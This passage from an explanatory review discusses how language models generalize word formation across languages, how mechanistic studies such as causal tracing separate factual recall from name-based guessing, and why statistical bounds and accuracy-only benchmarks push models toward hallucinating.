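GPT-4 fits people worse than GPT-J does on both variable suffixes, although it was far more capable. Hofmann and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 relying even more heavily on token frequency. Their data support this for -ous, where the analogical model that counts every occurrence of a word matches GPT-4 on 80% of the adjectives, against 64% for the version that counts each word once. For -ive, the two versions match GPT-4 on only 50% and 44%. None of the four cognitive models predicts GPT-4's choices for -ive better than chance, so those choices remain unexplained.

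The human standard is also uncertain because speakers disagreed about some endings. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.899 for -ish but only 0.096 for -ive and 0.054 for -ous. Everyone chose "rebelorousness", but overall 13 speakers leaned towards -ity after -ous and nine towards -ness. A model could therefore often differ from the majority and still resemble many individual speakers. Hofmann and colleagues also tested the two language models differently. They read GPT-J's preferences from its probabilities, but they had no access to GPT-4's probabilities, so they prompted it to choose a noun.

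It is also uncertain whether adults generalize from the number of different words (type frequency). *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* cites a 2016 artificial-language experiment in which children aged five to seven relied only on type frequency, while adults appeared to follow how often words occurred (token frequency). If adults sometimes rely on token frequency, as GPT-J does, the model's behaviour is closer to that of humans than it seems.

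Hofmann and colleagues also compared how familiar people and GPT-J are with rare words from the Hoosier Lexicon. People find a word like "precancellation" familiar because they recognize its parts. As a stand-in for GPT-J's familiarity with a word, the researchers used its log probability after prompts such as "Real word:". Recognizable parts did not raise these scores, and words that had them scored slightly lower than the others, probably because they were slightly rarer. Across the whole lexicon, frequency accounted for 75% of the variation in GPT-J's scores but only 37% of the variation in people's ratings.

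Janet Pierrehumbert, one of the researchers, told Ravindran (2025) in *Q&As with Janet B. Pierrehumbert* that she found this failure to build a human-like mental lexicon "very striking". She thinks it probably helps to explain why language models need so much training data. But a probability and a familiarity rating measure different things. A good predictor of text should give "precancellation" a low probability because the word is rare, even if the predictor easily recognizes its parts. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-J fails to recognize them.

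### Harder words, other languages and newer models

English nouns in -ness need only one suffix, but a Turkish word can carry many, as in "evlerimde" ("in my houses"), which combines "house", a plural, "my" and "in". In *Evaluating Morphological Compositional Generalization in Large Language Models*, Ismayilzada, Circi and colleagues (2024) gave models a root and a list of endings, not necessarily in the right order, and asked for the finished word. They repeated the test with made-up roots, each defined by a real word, and ran both versions in Turkish and Finnish.

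GPT-4 did best, while Gemini 1.5, Aya-23 and Qwen 2.5 barely beat a program that put the endings in random order. Even GPT-4 was 43 percentage points behind native speakers on real Turkish roots and 51 points behind on nonce roots. The gaps in Finnish were about 41 and 49 points. Switching to nonce roots lowered GPT-4's score by about 10 points in each language and the speakers' by 3 points or less. In Turkish, GPT-4's accuracy also fell almost to zero as the number of endings grew, while people's accuracy did not fall consistently, so knowing each ending was evidently not enough to combine them reliably.

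In Arabic, a root's consonants interleave with a pattern to form a word. The root k-t-b, which relates to writing, gives "maktub" ("written"). In *Morphemes Without Borders*, Alakeel, Qwaider and colleagues (2026) combined 20 invented, or nonce, roots with five patterns and asked seven models for the resulting words. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored highest on both real and nonce roots. ALLaM and Fanar, two models built mainly for Arabic, failed to generalize to the nonce roots, which suggests that they had memorized many of the real words.

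This had little to do with how the models split up words. Fanar's developers designed its tokenizer to split Arabic words between their meaningful parts, whereas GPT-4's tokenizer cuts them into more than three pieces on average, mostly in the wrong places.

The amount of experience with a pattern seems to matter more. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) tested this with Spanish verbs such as "decir", whose irregular stem in "digo" ("I say") also appears in "diga". When 10% of the training verbs followed this pattern, all five models were less accurate on such verbs than on others. When 90% did, accuracy on them reached 88 to 90%. But none of the models treated made-up verbs as people do.

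*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) used a new wug test in four languages and found that the number of speakers predicted models' accuracy better than the complexity of the grammar did. Languages with more speakers usually have more text to train on, so this too suggests that accuracy depends on experience with the language. But the test can't separate rules from analogy, because its nonce words are real words with a different first consonant, and a model could inflect each one by copying the real word it resembles.

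Nobody seems to have repeated the -ity and -ness comparison on a model from 2025 or 2026. One obstacle is that the cognitive models need the language model's own training data, which few developers publish. Current models may not share GPT-J and GPT-4's reliance on token frequency.

The best recent evidence on nonce words comes from tests that use them in sentences. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4-Flash and several smaller models. In one experiment, a few sentences introduced a "glempkit" as a container, which someone rinsed and corked, and a "tropmir" as a substance. The models then had to choose the more natural phrase, either "sipping the glempkit", meaning its contents, or "chipping the tropmir", as if it were an object. People chose "sipping the glempkit" 94% of the time, GPT-5.4 75% and DeepSeek V4-Flash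 55%, which is close to chance. GPT-5.4 could evidently extend a pattern of meaning to a noun introduced only a few sentences earlier.

English speakers say "the cat that was asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", although "the sleeping cat" is fine. They partly extend this restriction to made-up adjectives like "asneld", but the models did not extend it in the same way. The table shows how often the adjective came before the noun, as a percentage.

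| | "asleep" and similar | "sleeping" and similar | "asneld" and similar | "blelming" and similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 78 | 62 | 88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5 | 95 | 75 | 65 |

GPT-5.4 had learned the restriction for the real words, but with made-up ones its preference was, if anything, reversed. Yet when Bonial and colleagues asked the models directly, they distinguished the two kinds of made-up adjective almost every time. The comparison with people is loose, since the people produced sentences and GPT-5.4 chose between two sentences. Still, the model seems to have stored the restriction word by word. This failure might even be expected if the model works by analogy, because "asneld" also resembles "active" and "ample", which can go before nouns.

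### Does a good fit reveal the mechanism?

Even a perfect match between GPT-J's choices and the analogical model's would not prove that GPT-J computes by analogy, because very different computations can produce the same choices. The analogical model works from a list of stored words. GPT-J has no such list, only about six billion weights that were adjusted together during training.

*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) gives an example of how behaviour can mislead. Jian and Manning had earlier followed the small model GPT-2 through its training and found that it began to treat verbs like "give" and "sell" differently from verbs like "go" and "walk" about 50 training steps before it distinguished the verbs within each class. They concluded that it learned the abstract classes first.

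Houghton and Kapatsinski applied the same measurements to a simulated learner that keeps a separate record for each verb and shares nothing between them. It can't form classes, yet differences between classes appeared before differences within them in 85% of 5,400 runs. This was largely because classes count as distinct once verbs are reliably closer to their own class than to the other, however small the distances, whereas differences within a class must reach a fixed size to count. A pure memorizer can therefore look as if it has learned abstractions, and the reverse error might also be possible with a network that has learned them.

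Looking inside a model gives more direct evidence. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied the choice between "a" and "an" in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B (both 2024) and Gemma 3 1B (2025). They trained a probe on the input vectors of words whose spelling matches their sound, like "banana" and "apple". Across the three models, the probe correctly classified 129 of 132 exceptions, like "university" and "hour". So a single direction in the input vectors recorded whether a word starts with a vowel sound.

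To test whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee made nonce words that had no spelling. Each was a random vector with the same general statistics as the vectors of real words, and Kim and Lee varied only its component in the vowel direction. They put each vector into a Chinese sentence for the models to translate, so that the English had to begin "I saw a" or "I saw an". As the vowel component grew, the models' preference shifted from "a" to "an".

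Everything else about the nonce word stayed the same, so one abstract feature was enough to change the choice, as it would be under a rule. Kim and Lee call only the behaviour "rule-like" and do not claim that the models contain a symbolic rule. An analogical model that judged similarity by this feature alone would behave the same way. The choice of article is also almost perfectly regular, and a network may well treat -ive and -ous differently from articles.

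Kim and Lee also asked the models directly whether the nonce noun began with a vowel sound. Changing the vowel component had only a weak and inconsistent effect on the answers. A model's answers about a word can differ from how it uses the word in writing, so GPT-4's stated preferences may not match the nouns it would have written.

Analogy also has limits as an explanation of how people generalize. Someone could infer that a counterfeit scarf is still a scarf because a counterfeit purse is still a purse. *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?* (2025) found that this kind of reasoning gives the right results in many cases but cannot account for all of them.

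The evidence for GPT-J therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Hofmann and colleagues make: its new nouns reflect the particular words it read and how often it read them, whether or not it compares a new adjective with stored examples. Even this weaker claim bears on how productive generalization relates to factual recall. Houghton and Kapatsinski argue that in a network like this, knowledge of one word may be inseparable from knowledge of its class. If so, reading "manipulativeness" many times would change the same weights both to store that word and to make the model more likely to add -ness to "pepulative".

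In that case, forming words and recalling facts would not need separate stores. Stored examples could still help more with forming words, because words similar to "pepulative" are good evidence about its noun, while the birthplaces of people with similar names are poor evidence about where a stranger was born.

Stored words can also interfere with forming new ones. According to *MORFES* (2026), a test of Modern Greek word forms, Weissweiler and colleagues found in 2023 that language models asked to inflect a made-up word sometimes return a form of a common real word instead. This error is the reverse of inventing a birthplace, because the model recalls a word when it should have followed the pattern.

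## How can recall be told apart from a good guess?

A language model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have stored her birthplace, or it may be guessing from her Swedish-sounding name, as it could for anyone called Lindgren. The answer is correct either way, so it doesn't show which happened. Researchers have therefore looked inside models for the steps involved in recall.

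### From a name to an attribute

The correct continuation of "Beats Music is owned by" is "Apple". Several groups have traced how models get there, and their accounts mostly agree on three steps:

1. Attention heads in the first layers gather the pieces of the name at its last subword token. A model reads from left to right, so this is the first position that can draw on the whole name.
2. MLPs in the early and middle layers add attributes of the company to the vector at that position.
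3. Attention heads in later layers carry the requested attribute to the end of the prompt, where the answer starts. Information about the question ("is owned by") has already arrived there.

Much of the evidence comes from *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), in which Geva, Bastings and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL (2019, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J. They used *attention knockout*, which blocks one position from attending to another in a few neighbouring layers. When they blocked the end of the prompt from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the correct answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking it from attending to the other words in earlier layers reduced the probability by 35 to 45%.

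To see what the name's vector contained, the researchers converted it into probabilities for words, as the model normally does only after its last layer. For Joe Montana, GPT-J's top words included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia passages about it. Switching off the early MLPs in GPT-2 XL lowered that share by about 88%, while switching off attention lowered it by less than 30%. The answer ranked about 1,000th in the name's vector on average, so the later attention heads have to select it from many other associations.

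In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied in more detail how Pythia 2.8B (2023) recalls a narrower kind of fact, which of three sports an athlete plays. For names of two subword tokens, the gathering step roughly added a vector for the first name to a vector for the last name. Five MLP layers then turned the sum into a vector from which a linear probe could read the sport. A single attention head did most of the extraction. When the team replaced that head's layer and everything after it with a probe built from the head's weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The probe also worked fairly well when the model had read only the name, so Pythia looks up the sport before it reads the rest of the prompt.

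### Causal tracing

*Activation patching* means taking activations from one run of a model, inserting them into a run on a different input, and measuring how the output changes. *Causal tracing* is a form of it that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed to find where a fact enters the computation. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every activation.
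2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the input vectors of "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one clean vector, at a chosen position and layer.

Two differences in the probability of "Seattle" then matter:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

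Suppose the probability is 0.50 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.30 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.40 and the indirect effect is 0.20, so restoring one vector recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered GPT-2 XL's probability for the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last subword token of the name, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only an MLP's contribution there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Recovery peaked again in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which is unsurprising because the model is about to output the answer there. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject and retrieve them when the model reaches the end of the subject's name.

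Later work supports the general picture but not every detail. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two peaks in four models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that attention contributes more to recall than MLPs do in models based on Qwen.

Models also don't seem to retrieve a fact from a single place. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, gave Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and Qwen3 8B (2025) prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". In some layers, they replaced the vectors for her name with those for Bill Gates, and they looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process "Angela Merkel" for the model to answer "German". Most facts required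 several layers, which were often not adjacent. Usually, a second, deeper set of layers could also produce the answer.

### Correct answers that nobody needed to remember

A weakness of all this work is how researchers choose their examples. Geva and colleagues, for instance, kept only prompts that the model completed correctly and treated the answers as recalled.

Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze had already described the problem in *E-BERT* (2019), where the model BERT named native languages that suited people's names even when it had no facts about those people. Such guesses are often right, since people with Italian-sounding names often do speak Italian. The three researchers therefore removed the questions with the most helpful names from LAMA, a standard collection of fill-in-the-blank facts. *A Survey on Knowledge-Enhanced Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) lists the effect on later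 models. K-Adapter's score, for example, fell from 7.0 to 3.7 on one part of the collection and from 29.1 to 23.0 on another. The model may have recalled some of the removed answers, so the drop doesn't measure how many were guesses.

Names can even outweigh what a prompt states. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) gives an example in which the prompt placed a man called Li Wei in Russia, but Mistral 7B v0.2 answered according to the cultural association of his name.

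A model can also answer correctly by luck. If Pythia guessed at random among three sports for 1,000 athletes it had no information about, a filter for correct answers would keep about 333 of them. The Google DeepMind team noted this problem in its own data and kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. That removes many lucky guesses, but not confident guesses based on a name.

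### Sorting four completions

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tried to separate these cases before looking inside the model. They built a separate dataset for each of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B (both 2023), because one model may have to guess an answer that another recalls. They ask three questions about each completion.

To count as recall, a model's answer must first be a *fact completion*. The prompt must ask for a fact, and the answer must be of the right type, such as a place when the prompt asks where someone was born.

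The answer also has to be *confident*. Saynova and colleagues count it as confident if it is among the model's top three answers for at least five wordings of the same question. They use answers that appear for only one wording as examples of guesswork.

Finally, they check whether the model could be relying on a *heuristic*, a shortcut based on surface cues. There are three kinds of cue:

- The name may suggest the answer. They have the model complete "[name] is a common name in the following country:" and see whether the original answer is in its top ten.
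- The wording may suggest it. They replace the name with "he", "she" or "it" and again look for the original answer in the top ten.
- The name may contain it. Llama 2 7B, for example, began the answer to "Limanaga, the capital city of" with "Lim".

No one can directly observe whether a model has memorized a fact, so Wikipedia page views from 2019 serve as a stand-in. A fact with a score above 1,000 counts as probably memorized. The following examples are all from GPT-2 XL.

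| Prompt and completion | Wordings that gave this answer | Page-view score | Cue found | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Benjamin later joined a number of" → "other" | – | – | – | Generic language modelling |
| "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" | 1 | 273 | – | Guesswork |
| "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | 6 | 0 | Name | Heuristics |
| "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 7 | 1,418 | None | Exact recall |

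"Other" is not a fact. "Ohio" is a place, but GPT-2 XL gave it for only one wording, and the recorded answer is Philadelphia. "Ukraine" is a confident answer about "Serok Nuvrome", a nonexistent person whose name Saynova and colleagues got from an online name generator. Only "Singapore" is a confident, correct answer about a fairly well-known person, with no cue that the filters could find.

Even "Singapore" may not be a clear case of recall, because Ong is a common surname there. The filter shows only that GPT-2 XL didn't list Singapore when asked where the name was common. Saynova and colleagues also give "Shibuya-kei, that was created in", completed with "Japan", as an example of recall. Shibuya is a district of Tokyo, so the name could hint at the answer, but the name filter covers only people. They acknowledge that their filters miss some cases and that names of things other than people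 also seem to act as cues.

### What the four scenarios look like inside

Causal tracing results differed across the scenarios. Exact recall in GPT-2 XL showed a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the end of the name, as Meng and colleagues had found. Generic language modelling had no such peak, and the late layers at the end of the prompt mattered most. Guesswork also depended on those late layers. For heuristics, no position stood out, although the end of the name mattered more than in generic text. Both Llama models gave similar results.

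Attention knockout in GPT-2 XL also separated the scenarios. The table gives the approximate fall in the answer's probability.

| | Blocking attention to the name | Blocking attention to the other words |
|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 80% | 15 to 45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

Blocking the name had almost no effect on heuristics overall, which is odd if the model is guessing from names. This is partly because the group combines two shortcuts. Blocking the name made the answer more likely when the cue was in the wording, presumably because the name had only been interfering, and slightly less likely when the cue was in the name itself. Saynova and colleagues say the small size of these effects still needs explaining.

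They then mixed 330 cases of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average again peaked at the end of the name, so someone who saw only that plot would conclude that the model was recalling facts, although two thirds of the cases were heuristics or guesswork. In a hypothetical example, if restoring that site brings back 60% of the lost probability for recalled facts and 10% for everything else, the average is still about 27%, which may well be the highest point on the plot.

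Confident answers can distort the average further. A guess's probability might fall from 0.04 to 0.02 under noise and rise to 0.03 after restoration. Restoring the vector recovers half of the loss, as in the "Seattle" example, but the indirect effect is 0.01 instead of 0.20. In a plain average, the recalled fact counts 20 times as much as the guess. Saynova and colleagues avoid this by dividing each indirect effect by the size of the total effect.

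They also checked the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, and Geva and colleagues also used it. The filters found a possible cue in 510 of the prompts, and only about 478 looked like candidates for exact recall. Some prompts gave the answer away, such as one that said a person played "the sport of ice", where the answer was "hockey". Eight contained the word "not", including "The expertise of medical association is not in the field of", for which "medicine" counted as correct. A cue shows only that a model could have guessed, so these figures don't prove the earlier conclusions wrong. The exact-recall results support the main earlier conclusion.

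*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) still uses CounterFact, and one of its examples is "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the answer. Causal tracing can't distinguish copying this answer from recalling it, because adding noise to the road's name also hides the word to be copied.

The four patterns can be distinguished, but the differences between them may not all come from recall. A small neural network given only causal-tracing results assigned completions to the right scenario 72 to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the scenarios also use different kinds of subjects: well-known ones for recall, obscure real ones for guesses and fabricated ones for heuristics. The network could be detecting how familiar a name is, which usually goes with recall but isn't the same thing. Some of the contrast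 may also reflect the model's confidence, because the end of the prompt became more important when Saynova and colleagues repeated the tracing on low-probability answers.

### When memory and a cue agree

"Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden" probably fits none of the four scenarios. The heuristics group contains only fabricated subjects, which excludes her, and if the filter links her name to Sweden, the answer can't count as exact recall. Saynova and colleagues discard such cases because they want clear examples and don't aim to classify every answer. But many ordinary facts are like this, since people often come from where their names suggest.

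For these facts, the model may be both recalling and guessing. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found four separate mechanisms that each add to the correct answer's score, and any one of them may be too weak to produce the answer alone. Suppose "Sweden" needs 3 points to beat the next-best answer, and memory and the name each add 2. The model then needs both to answer correctly.

Guessing nationality from a name may itself depend on memory. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) describes a system that predicts nationality by having language models list famous people with a similar name and then vote on where those people come from. For example, the name "Tanaka" suggests Japan because Kakuei Tanaka was Japanese. If models do something similar without being told to, guessing a stranger's country would involve real recall of facts about other people with similar names.

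Facts that go against the cue give better evidence of recall. A model that correctly places someone with an Italian-sounding name in Norway can't have got the answer from the name, though it could still have been lucky.

### Wrong answers and hidden ones

No published work seems to have retested the three criteria directly. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It examines wrong answers from Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 (both 2024). For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often occur together. Cheang and colleagues blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They counted an error as *associated* with the subject if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama made 1,406 associated errors and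 7,381 *unassociated* ones.

The associated errors depended on the same components as correct answers, including some not used in the sorting. In Llama, detectors based on the model's internal states or confidence barely distinguished these errors from correct answers, with AUROCs of about 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for unassociated errors. The recall circuit can therefore produce false answers as well as true ones. Its activity is evidence that the model used a stored association, but not that the association answers the question.

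Their groups don't fully separate recall from guessing, though. The correct answers include any that the model guessed from a name, the mixture Saynova and colleagues warned about. An error can also depend heavily on a name without involving any memory of the person. For example, GPT-2 XL answered that "Hirashima Hideyoshi", another name from the name generator, was a Japanese citizen, and the name was the only basis for that answer.

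Models can also store facts that a single completion doesn't reveal. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) gave more correct answers when it first recalled related facts, and that those facts helped even with its reasoning mode turned off. An answer that fails the confidence test may therefore be stored but hard to retrieve.

*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such facts by giving the model the start of an answer. For example, when asked which city hosted certain Olympic Games, the model gets either "P" for Paris, the correct answer, or the misleading "L", as in London. Either start changed most answers, but every model tested continued the correct one more confidently. Picking the more confident of the two answers gave a third to two thirds of the improvement that came from supplying the correct start alone. The models therefore favoured the right answer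 to some extent before they could produce it. For Olympic cities this is probably memory, but for a birthplace the model could be guessing from the person's name.

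## Why does training produce things that do not exist?

A model has to guess when a question concerns something it never read, and the training text itself indicates how often that will happen. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. To estimate the chance that the next item in a sample will be of a kind that hasn't appeared yet, they divided the number of kinds that appear exactly once ($n_1$) by the total number of items ($N$):

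$$P(\text{next item is new}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

This *Good-Turing estimate* has a simple justification. Any item in the sample could have arrived last. It would then have been new only if no other item in the sample was of the same kind, which is true of exactly $n_1$ of the $N$ items.

Suppose a tiny corpus contains ten statements of people's birthdays: five about Albert Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two strangers. Two people appear exactly once, so $n_1$ is 2, and the estimated chance that the next statement concerns someone new is about 20%. The estimate divides $n_1$ by the number of statements, so it is 20% even though half of the four people appear only once. Ten statements are too few for a reliable estimate. With a million, the estimate has a 99% chance of being within about 0.6 percentage points of the true value, by a guarantee in the supplement to *Evaluating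 large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this estimate to work out how often a model can be expected to produce false statements. One of its examples begins "Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday". People often write such sentences, so a good predictor of text has to give them some probability as a group. This is useful when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna", but if a model writes whole sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, because it has no way to know who ate what.

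Their result applies to *calibrated* models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when the forecast gives a 30% chance. Similarly, a model is calibrated if the statements that it produces with a given probability are, on average, equally probable in real text. For such models Kalai and Vempala proved a lower limit on the share of generated statements that are false. With probability at least $1 - \gamma$,

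$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \frac{n_1}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\gamma} - \sqrt{\frac{6 \ln(6/\gamma)}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents and $e^{-s}$ is the largest possible ratio of true statements to plausible false ones. The proof assumes ideal training data, in which each document contains at most one such statement and all of them are true. It also assumes that the data give no clue about which unseen statements are true, so that all of them are equally likely.

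At 99% confidence, the third term is 300 times the ratio of true to false statements. For sentences about lunch, this ratio is so small that the term is negligible. But each person has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so for birthdays the term is 0.82, which makes the bound useless.

The 2025 version by Kalai and colleagues copes with birthdays, and it also allows for prompts and for the answer "I don't know". It assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from the possible ones and independently of every other answer. Then, for any training method, with probability at least 99%,

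$$\text{error rate} \ge \frac{n_1}{N} - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6 \ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $n_1$ is the number of questions that the $N$ training examples answer exactly once, $|E|$ is the number of wrong answers to a question (364 for birthdays), and $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If a fifth of the examples are birthdays that appear once and the model is perfectly calibrated, the bound gives these values:

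| Training examples | Lowest possible error rate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | no limit (the formula is negative) |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 10 million | 15.3% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% |

Kalai and colleagues summarize the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a model should get at least 20% of them wrong. This approximation is good only for very large collections.

The proof has three steps:

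1. If someone's birthday never appeared in training, the model can't depend on the true date. One can imagine someone drawing the date at random after training has finished.
2. Now use the model as a sorter that labels dates valid or invalid, according to whether it gives them a probability above 1/364. In a test that is half true dates and half random wrong ones, it can do no better than a coin toss for these people.
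3. A calibrated model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts. If 20% of the test concerns unseen birthdays, the coin tosses produce about 10% sorting errors, and therefore about 20% false answers.

A model that always answered "I don't know" or repeated its training sentences would avoid all errors, but it would predict text poorly, and *pretraining*, the first stage of training, rewards prediction. If 90% of the texts about unknown people give a date, a model that gives one only 10% of the time scores worse, and training raises that probability. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the slope of the training loss along a simple change of this kind, so $\delta$ must be zero wherever training has reached a minimum.

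The bound can't be much improved, since a simple learner comes close to it. This learner memorizes every birthday it reads. For anyone else, it declines to answer as often as the texts do and otherwise picks a date at random. It is perfectly calibrated, and its only errors are these guesses, of which 364 in 365 are wrong.

### The same count for words and for facts

The formula $n_1/N$ is also Baayen's measure of productivity, $P$. *Analyzing Finnish Inflectional Classes through Discriminative Lexicon and Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains that $P$ builds on the Good-Turing estimate. The suffix in "spoonful" has a $P$ of 0.023, so the next noun with that suffix has about a 2.3% chance of being new to the corpus. Likewise, if 2.3% of birthday statements concern people who appear once, the next statement has about a 2.3% chance of concerning someone new. But the new noun will almost always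 be a good English word, while a guess at the new person's birthday will be right once in 365 times.

For a learner that memorizes what it reads and otherwise picks among well-formed candidates, this can be written as

$$\text{error rate} \approx \frac{n_1}{N} \times (\text{share of well-formed candidates that are wrong})$$

The second factor is 364/365 for birthdays and close to zero for nouns in -ful. $n_1/N$ measures how often a model has to go beyond its training text, and the second factor determines whether the result is a new word like "bootful" or a false birthday.

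Real models are worse than this simple learner at judging what is well formed. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, connected linguistic productivity to the probability of unseen events and tested how models of GPT-2's size handle rare sentences. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so they trained one GPT-2 model on 1.5 million real sentences and treated its output as an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate. Then they trained new models on a million sentences from that language. After about five passes through the data, GPT-2 medium estimated the probabilities of its training sentences almost exactly. But it underestimated the probability of new sentences, especially rare ones, and the models tended to overestimate the probability of ill-formed sentences. More training data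 reduced the underestimation but did not remove it. These are small models from 2019, and current ones rarely write ungrammatical sentences.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound assumes that unseen answers are equally likely, which is far from true for many facts. For example, surnames give clues to nationality, and a model that uses those clues will make fewer errors than the bound predicts. Kalai and Vempala themselves exclude people who always eat the same lunch, because a model could learn the habit.

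Invented books and articles are a bigger problem for the theory. Publishers and researchers advertise their work, so most references appear many times in the training text and very few appear only once. The bound therefore gives no reason for models to invent references, yet they are notorious for it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2026 article and suggest another cause: neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. The extra errors don't contradict the bound, because it is only a minimum.

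The experimental evidence is limited but favourable. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns, tests the link between errors, facts seen once and calibration, using statements about films. A true statement, for example, names the director of *Dune: Part Two*, and a false one names Christopher Nolan. According to Kalai and colleagues, the paper largely confirms the link.

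Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration isn't enough to stop a model from producing false statements. They define *innovation* as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. If the data contain only truths, every false statement must be new. They prove that, with high probability, a model that produces new statements will also produce some false ones, calibrated or not, and more training data can't prevent it. But they keep the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Much depends on this assumption, and it doesn't hold for "friquishness", because a pattern distinguishes that word from other unseen words and makes it correct. In a different mathematical setting, *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that the more often a learner may produce incorrect strings, the more collections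 of languages it can learn to generate.

False answers are still avoidable in a finished product, as Kalai and colleagues emphasize, because a model can decline to answer. Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to teach them to do this. This training reduces false answers but worsens calibration. GPT-4, for example, was less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage than before it.

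Models still guess, though. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three of them what "PGGB" stands for. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named a fund that supposedly trades on the New York Stock Exchange, although its name doesn't even fit the letters. (One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined in 2025 score each answer as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing.

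To show the effect, Kalai and colleagues gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. The safeguard lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so it would make the model look worse on an ordinary leaderboard. When each wrong answer lost a point, the safeguard raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28. They also stated the penalty in the question. At three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering. So the models were overconfident even when told the penalty. This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage caution, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing such scores have caused.

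### One mechanism for good and bad inferences?

The bound applies to any learner and doesn't explain how a transformer fills the gaps. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) propose that the same mechanism produces both the good guesses and the bad ones. They call it *out-of-context reasoning*, in which the model connects pieces of knowledge from its training instead of from the prompt.

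Suppose a model learns that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French, and that Raul lives in Paris. It may conclude that Raul speaks French, which is reasonable. Now suppose it also learns that Alice codes in Java. If it concludes that Raul codes in Java too, it has made the same kind of inference, but living in Paris doesn't influence which programming language someone chooses.

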